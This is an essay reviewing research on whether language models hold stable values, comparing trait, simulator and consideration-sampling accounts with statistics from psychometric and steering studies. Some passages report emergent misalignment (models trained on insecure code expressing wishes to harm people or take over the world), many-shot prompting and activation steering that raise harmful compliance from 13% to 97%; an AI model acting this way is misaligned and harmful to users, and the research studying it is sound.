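One can object that factor analysis describes how people differ, while repeated answers from one model are more like one person filling in the form 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues concede that they don't know whether a model is comparable to a population or an individual. But when GPT-3.5 scored higher on honesty and humility, it also scored higher on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. This is the opposite of the pattern in people, and it would be strange in an individual too.

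The reverse-scored items turned out to be an important clue. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated 56 models as 56 respondents, so that they could study differences between models directly. They used the fact that an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who just likes high numbers will agree with both. If F is a respondent's average answer to the first kind of item and R the average answer to the second, then on a five-point scale

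trait = 3 + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

A person who answers 4 and 2 gets a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 and 4 gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation between the two, ρ, will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among about 21,000 people, so the share was 9%. Among the models, ρ was +0.68, so the share was 84%. Across the five personality traits measured, bias explained 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

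Meyer and colleagues also show that a questionnaire can look reliable without measuring a trait, because a model that consistently picks high numbers will seem to have the trait if every high number counts towards it. When nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers easily passed the usual test of reliability, with scores of 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. When half the items were scored in each direction, reliability fell to about zero or below.

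Most of the 56 models were fairly small, but the ten proprietary ones included Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 models. These had about half as much bias as the open models, though still more than twice as much as the average person. Differences between models are also limited evidence about their values. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and if every model had the same firm values, any remaining differences would be mostly bias. That possibility doesn't fully vindicate the questionnaires, because the models' trait scores clustered near the neutral midpoint. But items such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a model, and Meyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

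*Utility Engineering* is less vulnerable to their criticism because it presents each pair of options in both orders. This serves the same purpose as reverse-scored items, since a model that always answers "A" chooses each option 50% of the time and isn't counted as having a preference.

Two later papers give more support to stable profiles. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models' profiles are fairly stable, and that personality is more stable than symptoms of mental illness. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models the same questionnaires repeatedly and found that the answers consistently helped identify which model had produced them, though less so across languages. It calls the profiles "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant". Both findings are compatible with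 those of Meyer and colleagues, who found that a model's bias is also stable, particularly within one kind of questionnaire, so a recognisable profile could partly reflect how the model tends to use the scale.

Questions about values have similar problems. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to open models with up to 72 billion weights. They asked each question plainly, then with the model's reply already started as "Certainly! I would select option", and then after a worked example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels and swapped letters for numbers. These changes should have no bearing on values, but they often changed the answers, especially in the smaller models. For some models, reading off the probability of "A"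 with a space in front instead of plain "A" could change more than half of the answers. The largest models were noticeably steadier. All of the models are old by now, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Do stated values predict choices?

A trait should also show up in what a model does. In the same experiments, Shen and colleagues wrote everyday scenarios for the survey questions. In one, a character's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the character either prepares a room or looks for an assisted living facility. The models' ratings of each action correlated only weakly, mostly at 0.1 to 0.3, with their answers to survey questions such as how important family is. The correlations remained weak after averaging over the different wordings, which should have cancelled some of the error.

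Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) ran a broader test in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. In each scenario, seven models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values. In a separate task, the models chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it. In the scenario about work in India, for example, one model disagreed with "social power" but then chose the description of making the team's decisions and ensuring that everyone kept to its timelines.

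The gap between stated values and chosen actions looks large or small depending on the measure. The main measure was an F1 score for how well the two tasks matched on the values a model rejected, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers estimated that random answers would score about 0.3. But only 14% to 19% of all items mismatched. Models agreed with most values, so many matches would have occurred by chance. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks, and the tasks were unrelated, 37.5% of items would mismatch. So for most of these models, the stated values helped predict the choices. The "actions" were also only descriptions to choose from, so the experiment compares two kinds of answer.

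Zhou and Ackerman tested behaviour more directly by asking models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models then judged pairs of pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since pieces they wrote when simply urged to do well won 76.8% of comparisons.

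In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones meant saving lives, so a trait theorist might object that a model with decent values would try hard either way. But the preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing compared with no outcome at all. When Zhou and Ackerman made the funded cause harmful, the writing got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against pieces with no cause attached. So some values do seem to affect the writing, perhaps because post-training targets harm directly, while the fine rankings from forced choices do not. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

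### Why a stable average is weak evidence for a trait

Even perfectly stable utilities would not favour the trait account much over the consideration-sampling account. Suppose a model has many considerations about outcome x, whose strengths have mean m and variance s². Each time it judges x, it draws n of them independently and averages their strengths. The average has mean m and variance s²/n, and is roughly normally distributed unless n is very small. This is the Thurstonian model with μ(x) = m and σ²(x) = s²/n. A model with no fixed opinion about x would therefore produce the same choice percentages as one with a true value of m and random error.

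Asking a model the same question repeatedly also can't show whether its answers come from stable values or from considerations the prompt makes salient. If the model answers with one letter and no reasoning, each letter has a fixed probability for that prompt. Ten answers give an estimate of that probability, and ten more will give about the same estimate under either account.

A prompt change that makes different considerations salient would distinguish the trait account from the sampling account. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* were mostly designed to avoid such changes. Adding a page of programming work or calling the options Red and Blue has no bearing on how much a sick child matters, so both accounts predict that the utilities will stay the same. The checks do rule out that the rankings are accidents of formatting, but they don't show which account is right.

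The low rate of cycles is slightly more informative. Each outcome appears in the prompt next to a rival, which could affect the considerations that the prompt makes salient. A kayak might seem frivolous next to a famine but attractive next to a cloud storage account. If such effects were large, an outcome's utility would depend on what it was compared with, and cycles should be common. They were rare in the largest models, which counts against a version of the sampling account in which everything in the prompt has a large effect. It counts less against a version in which the effects are small, because the outcomes in most triples from such a varied list differ too much in utility for a small shift to change their order.

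The trait theorist can fairly reply that people's traits are averages too. We call people generous because of how they act across many situations, even if they sometimes refuse to give. Few would call people's political views unreal just because they look steadier in Ansolabehere and colleagues' averages than in single answers. So it would be unfair to demand that a model give the same answer everywhere before we credit it with a value.

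However, this reply weakens the trait account's claim. Zaller and Feldman's imaginary person, 80% of whose considerations are liberal, also has a stable average as long as those considerations stay the same. If a stable average is enough for a trait, the two accounts agree about the average and differ only about the departures from it. Achen treats these departures as random error, whereas on the sampling account we could predict their direction from what the prompt made salient.

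The reply also requires a different measurement. To find out whether someone is generous, one would want to see them at work, at home and with strangers. *Utility Engineering* mostly uses one kind of question in one kind of setting, which is more like watching the same person many times at the same shop counter. An average over many settings would be better, but someone would have to decide which settings to include and how much each should count. For a person, the situations they actually live through settle this to some extent. But a model may write school essays for one user and make purchasing decisions for another, so the right average for a teacher could be the wrong one for a company.

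## Is the model playing a character, as the simulator account says?

On the simulator account, a teacher and a company may see different values in the same model because each is talking to a different character. The reasoning starts from pretraining, where working out who wrote a page helps the model predict how it continues. For example, the next line of a campaign speech depends on the candidate's party, and the next post in a forum quarrel on whose turn it is. A model that is good at prediction can continue text in many voices.

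Versions of this idea appeared in 2022 and 2023. Some AI safety researchers began calling language models simulators, to distinguish the system that generates a text from the characters in it, as the laws of physics are distinct from the objects they govern. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) describes two other versions. Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that a language model is a model of the agents connected with a text, such as its likely author, rather than an agent itself. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a model as role-playing a character that fits the context.

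### Guessing who is speaking

The account treats an answer as the result of an inference about the speaker:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c).

The probability that the model gives a particular answer is a sum over all possible characters. Each character's term is the probability that the character is speaking, given the prompt, multiplied by the probability that the character would give that answer.

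Suppose the prompt is the start of an interview with an unnamed person, who is either a retired police officer (90%) or a punk musician (10%). The officer would support a ban on fireworks with probability 70%, and the musician with probability 10%. The officer would say that pupils should call teachers by their first names with probability 20%, and the musician with probability 60%. The model's answer then supports the ban with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%, and first names with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 24%.

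If we add a line of swearing that the musician is six times as likely as the officer to say, the odds in favour of the officer fall from 9:1 to 9:6, which is 60% against 40%. Support for the ban falls 18 points to 46%, and support for first names rises 12 points to 36%. Swearing has no bearing on fireworks or teachers, but both answers move because both depend on who is speaking. Any other clue that changed only the odds between these two characters would move the answers in the same ratio of three to two.

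Answers within one conversation should also be consistent with each other. If the model now says that fireworks should be banned, its answer becomes part of the prompt and counts as further evidence. The probability of the officer rises from 60% to 91% (0.42/0.46), and support for first names drops back to about 23%.

The formula describes the pattern a model's answers should follow. The model doesn't have to keep a list of characters and compute the sum, and a character can be as vague as "someone who writes like this".

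### A superposition of perspectives

Kovač and colleagues tested whether prompts could change a model's values by accident. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT one questionnaire that scores ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, and another that scores six cultural values, such as individualism. In one experiment, each question followed a short conversation about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar. In another, it followed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a style of music. In a third, they wrote the question in different formats, including chat, a configuration file and C++ code. They asked every question separately, with 50 different orderings of the answer options.

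The conversations and the formats each produced statistically significant changes in all sixteen values, and the music paragraphs did so in thirteen. The model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence in C++ than in chat. Kovač and colleagues concluded that a model is less like an individual than like "a superposition of perspectives", from which each prompt selects one. They chose "perspective" because it is broader than "character". A model can also write like the automatic process that produces a log file, or like the thousands of people who may have written a large program.

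The C++ result fits the simulator account, since program files contain few expressions of kindness. A more mundane explanation is a bias in how the model uses the rating scale, like the one Meyer and colleagues measured, which shuffling the options doesn't remove. In Mazeika and colleagues' checks, programming work also made little difference to GPT-4o's utilities. But those checks used a later model, and forced choices instead of ratings, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

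A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), used a questionnaire and behavioural tasks to measure how stable models' values were across simulated conversations on different topics. The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were consistently more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. How much a model's values shift with the topic therefore depends partly on the model, which the superposition metaphor doesn't explain by itself. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) extends the metaphor to culture. It argues that the cultural patterns in models' answers are regularities produced by training and deployment, and don't reflect stable beliefs.

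### From many characters to one assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the current version of the simulator account, is mostly about how developers use post-training to narrow the range of characters a chatbot might play. All three authors work at Anthropic, and they say the underlying ideas are not new. In the paper's formal statement, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over characters, including many guesses about what "the assistant" in a conversation is like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of guesses that predicted the assistant's response and lowering the probability of those that predicted something else.

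Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A helpful assistant would slip a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After training on one example of an assistant doing this, the probability of malice is 0.005/(0.0099 + 0.005), or about 34%. After two, it is 96%. But if the user in the example had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have provided it, the example would not be evidence of malice.

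Training adjusts weights rather than applying Bayes' rule, but its results have followed this pattern. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This broader change disappeared when the user in the prompts requested the insecure code. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. These results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of what kind of person would respond that way, but are hard to explain if it only teaches the model what to do in cases like the examples.

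Marks and colleagues think post-training narrows the distribution of characters without reducing it to a single fixed one, so the prompt can still shift it. If the assistant starts with a probability of 99%, rather than the police officer's 90%, a clue that is six times as likely from another character lowers that probability only to 94%. Accidental clues should therefore matter less after post-training. Dozens of examples in the prompt of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests could still outweigh the high starting probability, which is how Marks and colleagues explain why that trick works.

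This account would be hard to distinguish from the trait account if the distribution over characters were narrow enough. A model that nearly always plays one character with stable values gives the same answers as a model that has those values. The two accounts would still differ on why the answers are stable and what happens when the prompt makes another speaker likely.

Post-training also seems to make models better at playing other characters on request. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as a person who cares a great deal about certain values, and measured how far those values then scored above the rest, on a scale where 0 means the instruction had no effect. On personal values, GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 and GPT-4 0.52, while LLaMA-65B, which had only been pretrained, reached 0.09. Some of the weaker models may just have been bad at questionnaires. But concentrating probability on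 one assistant would not by itself raise this score, so explaining why a model plays a part when told to may require something more, perhaps a general habit of following instructions.

### What the activations show

Researchers can look for characters in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the activations over many responses of one kind and subtract the average for another kind, which gives a direction. To test whether this direction affects what the model does, they add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering.

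Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and looked for the directions in the models' activations along which the roles differed most. In every model, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, fell almost at the consultant end of this direction, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activations when it answers normally and when it fully plays a role.

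Steering along the axis changed the identity the model gave. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B still gave its name as Qwen, but after steering away from the assistant it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Lu and colleagues also steered towards the assistant in two models that had only been through pretraining, and had them continue the words "My job is to". The steered models' continuations more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant and less often as having a religious purpose. This is good evidence that post-training builds the assistant out of characters the model had already learned.

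The map of roles is a little less impressive because Lu and colleagues included many responses in which the model played a role only partly and still called itself an AI. The main direction may therefore reflect how fully a model took on its role, as well as what the role was like.

They also tracked models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but little of the change from the previous response. The models seem to respond afresh to the latest message more than they build up evidence about a speaker over the conversation. Zaller and Feldman's accessibility axiom would lead us to expect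 such a strong effect of recency. The simulator account can allow for it if the latest message is the best clue about the speaker.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, complicate the idea that a model's characters are separate. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features that often match recognisable concepts. The model responded to emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about emotional characters.

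Features tied to the assistant stayed active when the model played a role. One feature, which makes the model reassure users that their feelings are valid, was active in at least 99.5% of responses, whether the model answered as the assistant, the robot or the dog. Another, linked to being an artificial system, was active in 47% to 99% of responses, depending on the role. In the stories, nearly all of these features were inactive. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model adds a role to the assistant, whereas a character in a story has little of the assistant in it.

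They confirmed the main findings on one other small model and relied on a language model to interpret each feature, so the details may not hold for larger systems. But if the result is right, "the assistant" and "the dog" aren't really rival guesses about who is speaking. The formula would need to include characters such as "the assistant pretending to be a dog", whose values could be mostly the assistant's. It would then matter whether a model treats a request for a school essay as a role or as a story, which nobody has checked for Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks.

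### Values with and without an instruction

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a value works the same way inside a model when the model is told to express it as when it does so unprompted. They had several open models answer about 26,000 real user questions twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value, such as excitement and novelty. Another model judged whether each response expressed the value. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues then subtracted the average activations of responses that didn't express the value from those of responses that did, which gave an "intrinsic" direction from the uninstructed responses and a "prompted" direction from the instructed ones.

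The two directions for the same value partly overlapped, and the shared part seems to represent the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues compared the shared parts of all ten values, similar values such as benevolence and universalism were close together and conflicting ones were farther apart, roughly as psychologists find in people.

They removed from each direction the part that pointed along the other, then steered with the remainder to see what the two directions did not share. The table shows how much steering raised the target value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

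| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the overlap between the two directions was removed, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, but the intrinsic direction lost most of its effect. The two were about equal in free-form answers, so the difference may have more to do with filling in questionnaires than with values.

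Most of what the prompted directions had in common was obedience. Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one left something similar for all ten values. Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average of these differences while giving it harmful requests and an instruction to comply. On one standard test, the share of requests it complied with at least once in several attempts rose from 13% to 97%. An instruction to value excitement therefore makes an excitement-loving speaker likely and also strengthens a general tendency to do as the prompt says. The formula for guessing the speaker leaves out this tendency.

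The "intrinsic" direction may be weaker evidence for the trait account than its name implies, though. Some of those 26,000 questions must have invited a particular value more than others did, so the direction could partly reflect what the user had just brought up. On the consideration-sampling account, this is how a model would express a value without being instructed to.

### Could any answer be some character's answer?

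The obvious worry about the simulator account is that it can explain anything, because whatever a model answers, one can imagine a character who would have answered that way. If every prompt gets its own character, the account fits all possible results. Marks and colleagues show how easily this can happen, although they are open about which of their explanations are guesses. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly works out that 3 + 5 is 8, then answers that this is wrong, and then takes that back. Few people behave like that. The best guess Marks and colleagues offer is that the model was trying to portray an assistant with contradictory traits and did it badly. If odd answers can be explained as failed portrayals, it is hard to say what would count against the account.

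Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user is about to flip a coin. Heads means that the assistant will get a simple probability problem, and tails means that it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. This seems to support the trait account, because a preference that affects even a coin flip in someone else's message looks like a property of the model and not of a character. Marks and colleagues reply that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. That could be true, but it abandons the idea that the speaker determines the answer.

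Even when the model is playing a character, its answers may not reveal which one. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to give the same denial either by playing an Alice who lies or by switching to Bob, who honestly doesn't know.

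A defender can fairly reply that Bob would also know nothing about 2023, so follow-up questions can separate him from a lying Alice. More generally, the account can be tested as long as the characters are few compared with the questions. If the only characters are the police officer and the musician, a single number, the odds between them, has to explain every shift in every answer, and most conceivable patterns of answers would refute the account. Lu and colleagues found that between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the differences among their role-play activations, which suggests that the number of dimensions isn't too large for such a test. But they measured activations under explicit role prompts, and no one has shown that models' answers to value questions vary in so few ways.

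An explanation in terms of characters is also more convincing if researchers name the character before they see the answer. Much of the evidence from training fails this test, because the insecure-code result surprised researchers and the explanation in terms of characters came afterwards. Tice and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence. They added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, or behaving well, to the pretraining text, and the finished assistants behaved worse or better to match. One would predict this result if models learn what an assistant is like from such descriptions.

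Researchers can use a model's activations to identify its character independently of what it says. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B and other models a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. A model's position on the Assistant Axis in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. This prediction could have failed, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because distance from the assistant doesn't show which character has replaced it. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

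The simulator account is most vulnerable when the character stays the same. Suppose it is certain from the interview that the police officer is speaking, and the interview then includes a report of a child who lost a finger to a firework. A real officer might well support a ban more strongly, because the injury is a reason for one. But in the formula as written, the prompt can affect an answer only by changing who is likely to be speaking, so the model's support for the ban should stay at 70%. A defender could let the officer's answer depend on what he has just heard, but then he is answering from salient considerations, and the simulator account includes the consideration-sampling account instead of competing with it. The defender could instead say that the speaker is now a different character, a police officer who has been thinking about injuries, but that makes the account impossible to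 refute.

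## Where do the three accounts predict different answers?

If a police officer reads about an injured child and then supports a fireworks ban more strongly, both the simulator account and the consideration-sampling account can explain the result if they are stated loosely. To tell the accounts apart, we have to state what each one predicts before seeing the answers. This is hardest for the consideration-sampling account, because Zaller and Feldman's axioms don't specify how many considerations go into an answer or how much a reminder counts, and both turn out to matter a good deal.

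### A small model of answering

Suppose that a respondent, either a person or a language model, draws n considerations independently and answers with the majority. Each draw favours yes with probability p. For an odd n, the chance of a yes is

P(yes) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of draws that favour yes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. If this chance is q, two separate askings give the same answer with probability q² + (1 − q)².

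Zaller and Feldman imagine a person 80% of whose considerations are liberal, so p = 0.8 if yes is the liberal answer. With one draw, this person has an 80% chance of saying yes and a 68% chance of giving the same answer when asked twice. These chances rise to 90% and 81% with three draws, and to 98% and 96% with nine.

We cannot safely infer from high agreement among a language model's answers that it averaged many considerations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are bad at drawing a varied answer in a single call, even when they can describe the right spread of answers. The paper attributes this to the scores the models give to tokens, and traces the problem to post-training. If post-training leaves a model in saturation, where it gives nearly all its probability to one answer,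 its answers will agree however few considerations were involved.

Now add a reminder just before the question. Let the respondent's store have a total weight of 10, and let the reminder have a weight of 5, all of it for yes. The chance that any one draw favours yes rises from p to

p′ = (10p + 5) / 15.

The table shows the chance of a yes answer before and after the reminder.

| p | One draw | Nine draws |
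|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% → 40% | 0.1% → 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% → 67% | 50% → 86% |
| 0.9 | 90% → 93% | 99.9% → almost 100% |

With one draw, the chance of yes rises by about 0.30 for the respondent who leaned strongly towards no, 0.17 for the evenly divided respondent and 0.03 for the third. With nine draws, it rises by about 0.27, 0.36 and almost nothing. Researchers usually expect ambivalent respondents to move most, as they did in the question-order experiments on abortion, welfare and defence. In this example, among odd numbers of draws from one to nine, the evenly divided respondent moves most only with seven or nine.

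The effect of a reminder also depends on the size of the store. Suppose the respondent who leans towards no has thought about the issue a lot and has a store of weight 100. The same reminder then raises the chance per draw only from 10% to 14%, and with nine draws the answer barely changes. "Settled" can mean that someone's considerations are one-sided or that they have many of them, and a reminder has quite different effects in the two cases.

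When a language model answers in one token, anything that adds a fixed amount to the score for "yes" changes the probability of "yes" most when that probability starts near 50%. Adding 1 to the score raises 50% to 73%, but 10% to only 23% and 90% to 96%. The addition could come from a good reason, a different speaker or a bias toward whichever option comes first. Finding that a model's answers shift most when they start near 50% is therefore weak evidence for the consideration-sampling account.

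### What each account predicts

Other comparisons are more useful. The table sets out what should happen under each account, taking the plainest version of each.

| Comparison | Consideration-sampling account | Trait account | Simulator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase, or a reminder of a known reason | A paraphrase does little unless it makes other reasons salient; a reminder moves the answer towards its side | Neither does much beyond random error | Either matters only if it suggests a different speaker |
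| Reasons for one side, or for both | One-sided reasons move the answer their way; balanced ones pull it towards the middle | Neither does much | The answer moves towards what the likely author of such a text would think |
| An ambivalent question, or a settled one | Answers already on the reminder's side hardly move; which others move most depends on n and the size of the store | Close calls change more often, in no consistent direction | Answers move most where the likely characters disagree |
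| Questions on the same topic, or on unrelated ones | Only questions the reason bears on should shift | Neither should shift | Unrelated answers should shift together |
| Removing the added text but keeping the model's earlier answers | The shift fades, unless those answers repeat the reason | There was no shift to remove | The shift persists, because the answers still point to the same speaker |

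The reminder has to be of something the model already knows, because new facts can change answers under the trait account too. A person with perfectly stable values will change their choice on learning that one of two treatments has a serious side effect. But a model already knows that sick children suffer, so if reminding it of this changes its answer, defenders of the trait account have to explain why.

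Paraphrasing questions is a poor way to distinguish the accounts, since all three allow it to have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models 92 policy questions from an American voter survey under five alternative framings, and the same models looked similarly partisan throughout. One framing told the model to answer as a language model instead of as a voter. On the simulator account, this change of speaker should affect the answers, unless the models were answering as the usual assistant all along.

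Balanced reasons can shift answers in the small model. If the added weight of 5 is split evenly between yes and no, the evenly divided respondent stays at 50%, but with one draw the respondent at 10% moves to 23%. The consideration-sampling account therefore predicts that adding a paragraph of pros and cons will make answers drift towards the middle. But a careful, even-handed author might also give middling answers, so the simulator account can often make the same prediction.

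Testing whether answers shift across unrelated topics is a sharper test, but such topics are hard to choose. A reminder about fairness bears on taxes, school admissions and the division of housework, so a shift in answers on all three could still come from one salient consideration.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) points out that people keep their experiences and political identities when nobody mentions them, whereas a model session has only the identities the prompt supplies. If an experimenter deletes the reminder and starts a fresh conversation, all three accounts predict that the model will go back to its old answer, because nothing else has changed. The table therefore keeps the model's earlier answers in place.

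### Likely answers and ideal answers

None of this explains which considerations a model uses when the prompt doesn't supply any. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) give a partial answer in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, proposing that when a model picks one of many possibilities, its choice combines what is statistically likely with what is ideal.

The researchers tested this with an invented hobby, "glubbing", so that GPT-4's prior knowledge wouldn't interfere. GPT-4 read how many hours each of a hundred people spent glubbing, with a grade from A+ to D- beside each number. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. When the researchers asked for the average, GPT-4 gave roughly 45 whatever the grades were. When they asked it to pick a sample number of hours, its picks averaged 46.7 if more hours earned better grades and 36.5 if fewer did. The picks averaged 44.95 if the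 best grades went to numbers near the mean. Random grades made no significant difference.

They then tried 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, GPT-4 gave the average (A), the ideal (I) and a plain answer (S) with no mention of either. The pull towards the ideal is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I),

which is positive when the plain answer lies on the ideal's side of the average. If a model put the average at 4 hours, the ideal at 2 and the plain answer at 3.5, α would be 0.5. It was positive for 304 of the 444 quantities that could be scored, or 68%, where chance would give half. Across the models tested, the share ran from 54% to 78%. Most models that had only been through pretraining showed the effect too, and it was usually stronger after post-training.

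In a mock medical task, GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, and 26 of the estimates fell on the same side of its own average as the ideal. The ideal was usually a quicker recovery, so a hospital that relied on such estimates might discharge people too early. Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared the strength of the pull toward the ideal in the model and in people, and found almost no correlation across quantities (−0.02).

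This theory is about sampling answers and doesn't mention reasons, but the glubbing result is roughly what the consideration-sampling account predicts. The grades made "more is better" or "less is better" salient, and GPT-4's picks shifted accordingly, although nobody had asked for a good number. A sceptic could reply that the grades changed what GPT-4 took the request to mean, since a sensible reader would take a hundred grades as a hint about which number to pick. The theory also doesn't explain why the picks shifted by about 8.5 hours downwards but only 1.7 upwards.

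If the prompt contains no reminder, we can't use the consideration-sampling account to predict which way an answer will lean unless someone has measured the model's store of considerations. Sivaprasad and colleagues would guess that the answer leans towards whatever the model treats as ideal, which we can find out by asking it a separate question.

### A prior, an environment and some reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, offer a more general framework. They describe a model's expressed values as a list of ten scores, v, for values such as power, tradition and benevolence, and break the list into a sum:

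v = v_P + Δv_E + Δv_C + ε.

The prior, v_P, is what the model expresses when it answers directly with no background instructions. The environment term, Δv_E, is the shift caused by the situation in the prompt, and the cognition term, Δv_C, is the shift caused by reasoning in writing before answering. The remainder, ε, is whatever the sum of these three terms misses, including any interaction between the prompt and the reasoning.

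One study tested 106 models on 242 items from the World Values Survey. It presented each item with 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and social hierarchy significantly affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while universalism and benevolence barely changed.

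Written reasoning made the models a little less sensitive to the backgrounds overall. The researchers' measure of sensitivity fell 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39, although sensitivity to risk rose 13%. The overall fall doesn't show that reasoning enlarges the sample of considerations, because a larger sample could raise or lower the total, depending on the mix of questions. In the small model, going from one draw to nine makes a reminder matter more on an evenly divided question and less on a lopsided one.

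Zhang and colleagues also used the framework to predict the least demanding way to shift each value in two small models. The options were a prompt, written reasoning, further training and a new round of pretraining. On a separate dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right, but guessing "prompt" every time would have been right in 17 cases, because a prompt was enough in that many. All 12 of the framework's predictions of a prompt were right, compared with only two of the other eight.

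The prior is much like a trait, and the framework is a sensible way to record how far a model departs from it. It doesn't help to choose between the two explanations of the departures, though. Each background described a person in a situation, so it changed the likely speaker and the salient considerations together. The environment term also comes from a curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the size of each shift,

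|shift| ≈ |χ|s − γs²,

where s is the intensity of the pressure, χ is the initial sensitivity and γ is how quickly the effect levels off. The bars around "shift" discard its direction. A reminder of the needs of others should raise benevolence on the consideration-sampling account, but a fall of the same size would fit this curve equally well.

### Can salience explain everything?

Suppose a model favours a policy under one prompt and opposes it under another. If the changed answer is the only evidence that the prompts made different considerations salient, then explaining the change by salience is circular, and no result could count against the account.

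Zaller and Feldman found this kind of problem in rival accounts. Some researchers had suggested that people's answers are stable when their attitudes are "crystallized", but nobody had said how to measure crystallization apart from the stability it was supposed to explain. The two also thought "measurement error" was mostly another name for unexplained variance. But they conceded that they could directly test only the ambivalence axiom of their own three. They had to test the other two, which involve salience, through their consequences.

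The small model shows how easily the account can fit anything. With one draw, a rise in yes answers from p to q always matches a reminder of weight

w = 10(q − p) / (1 − q).

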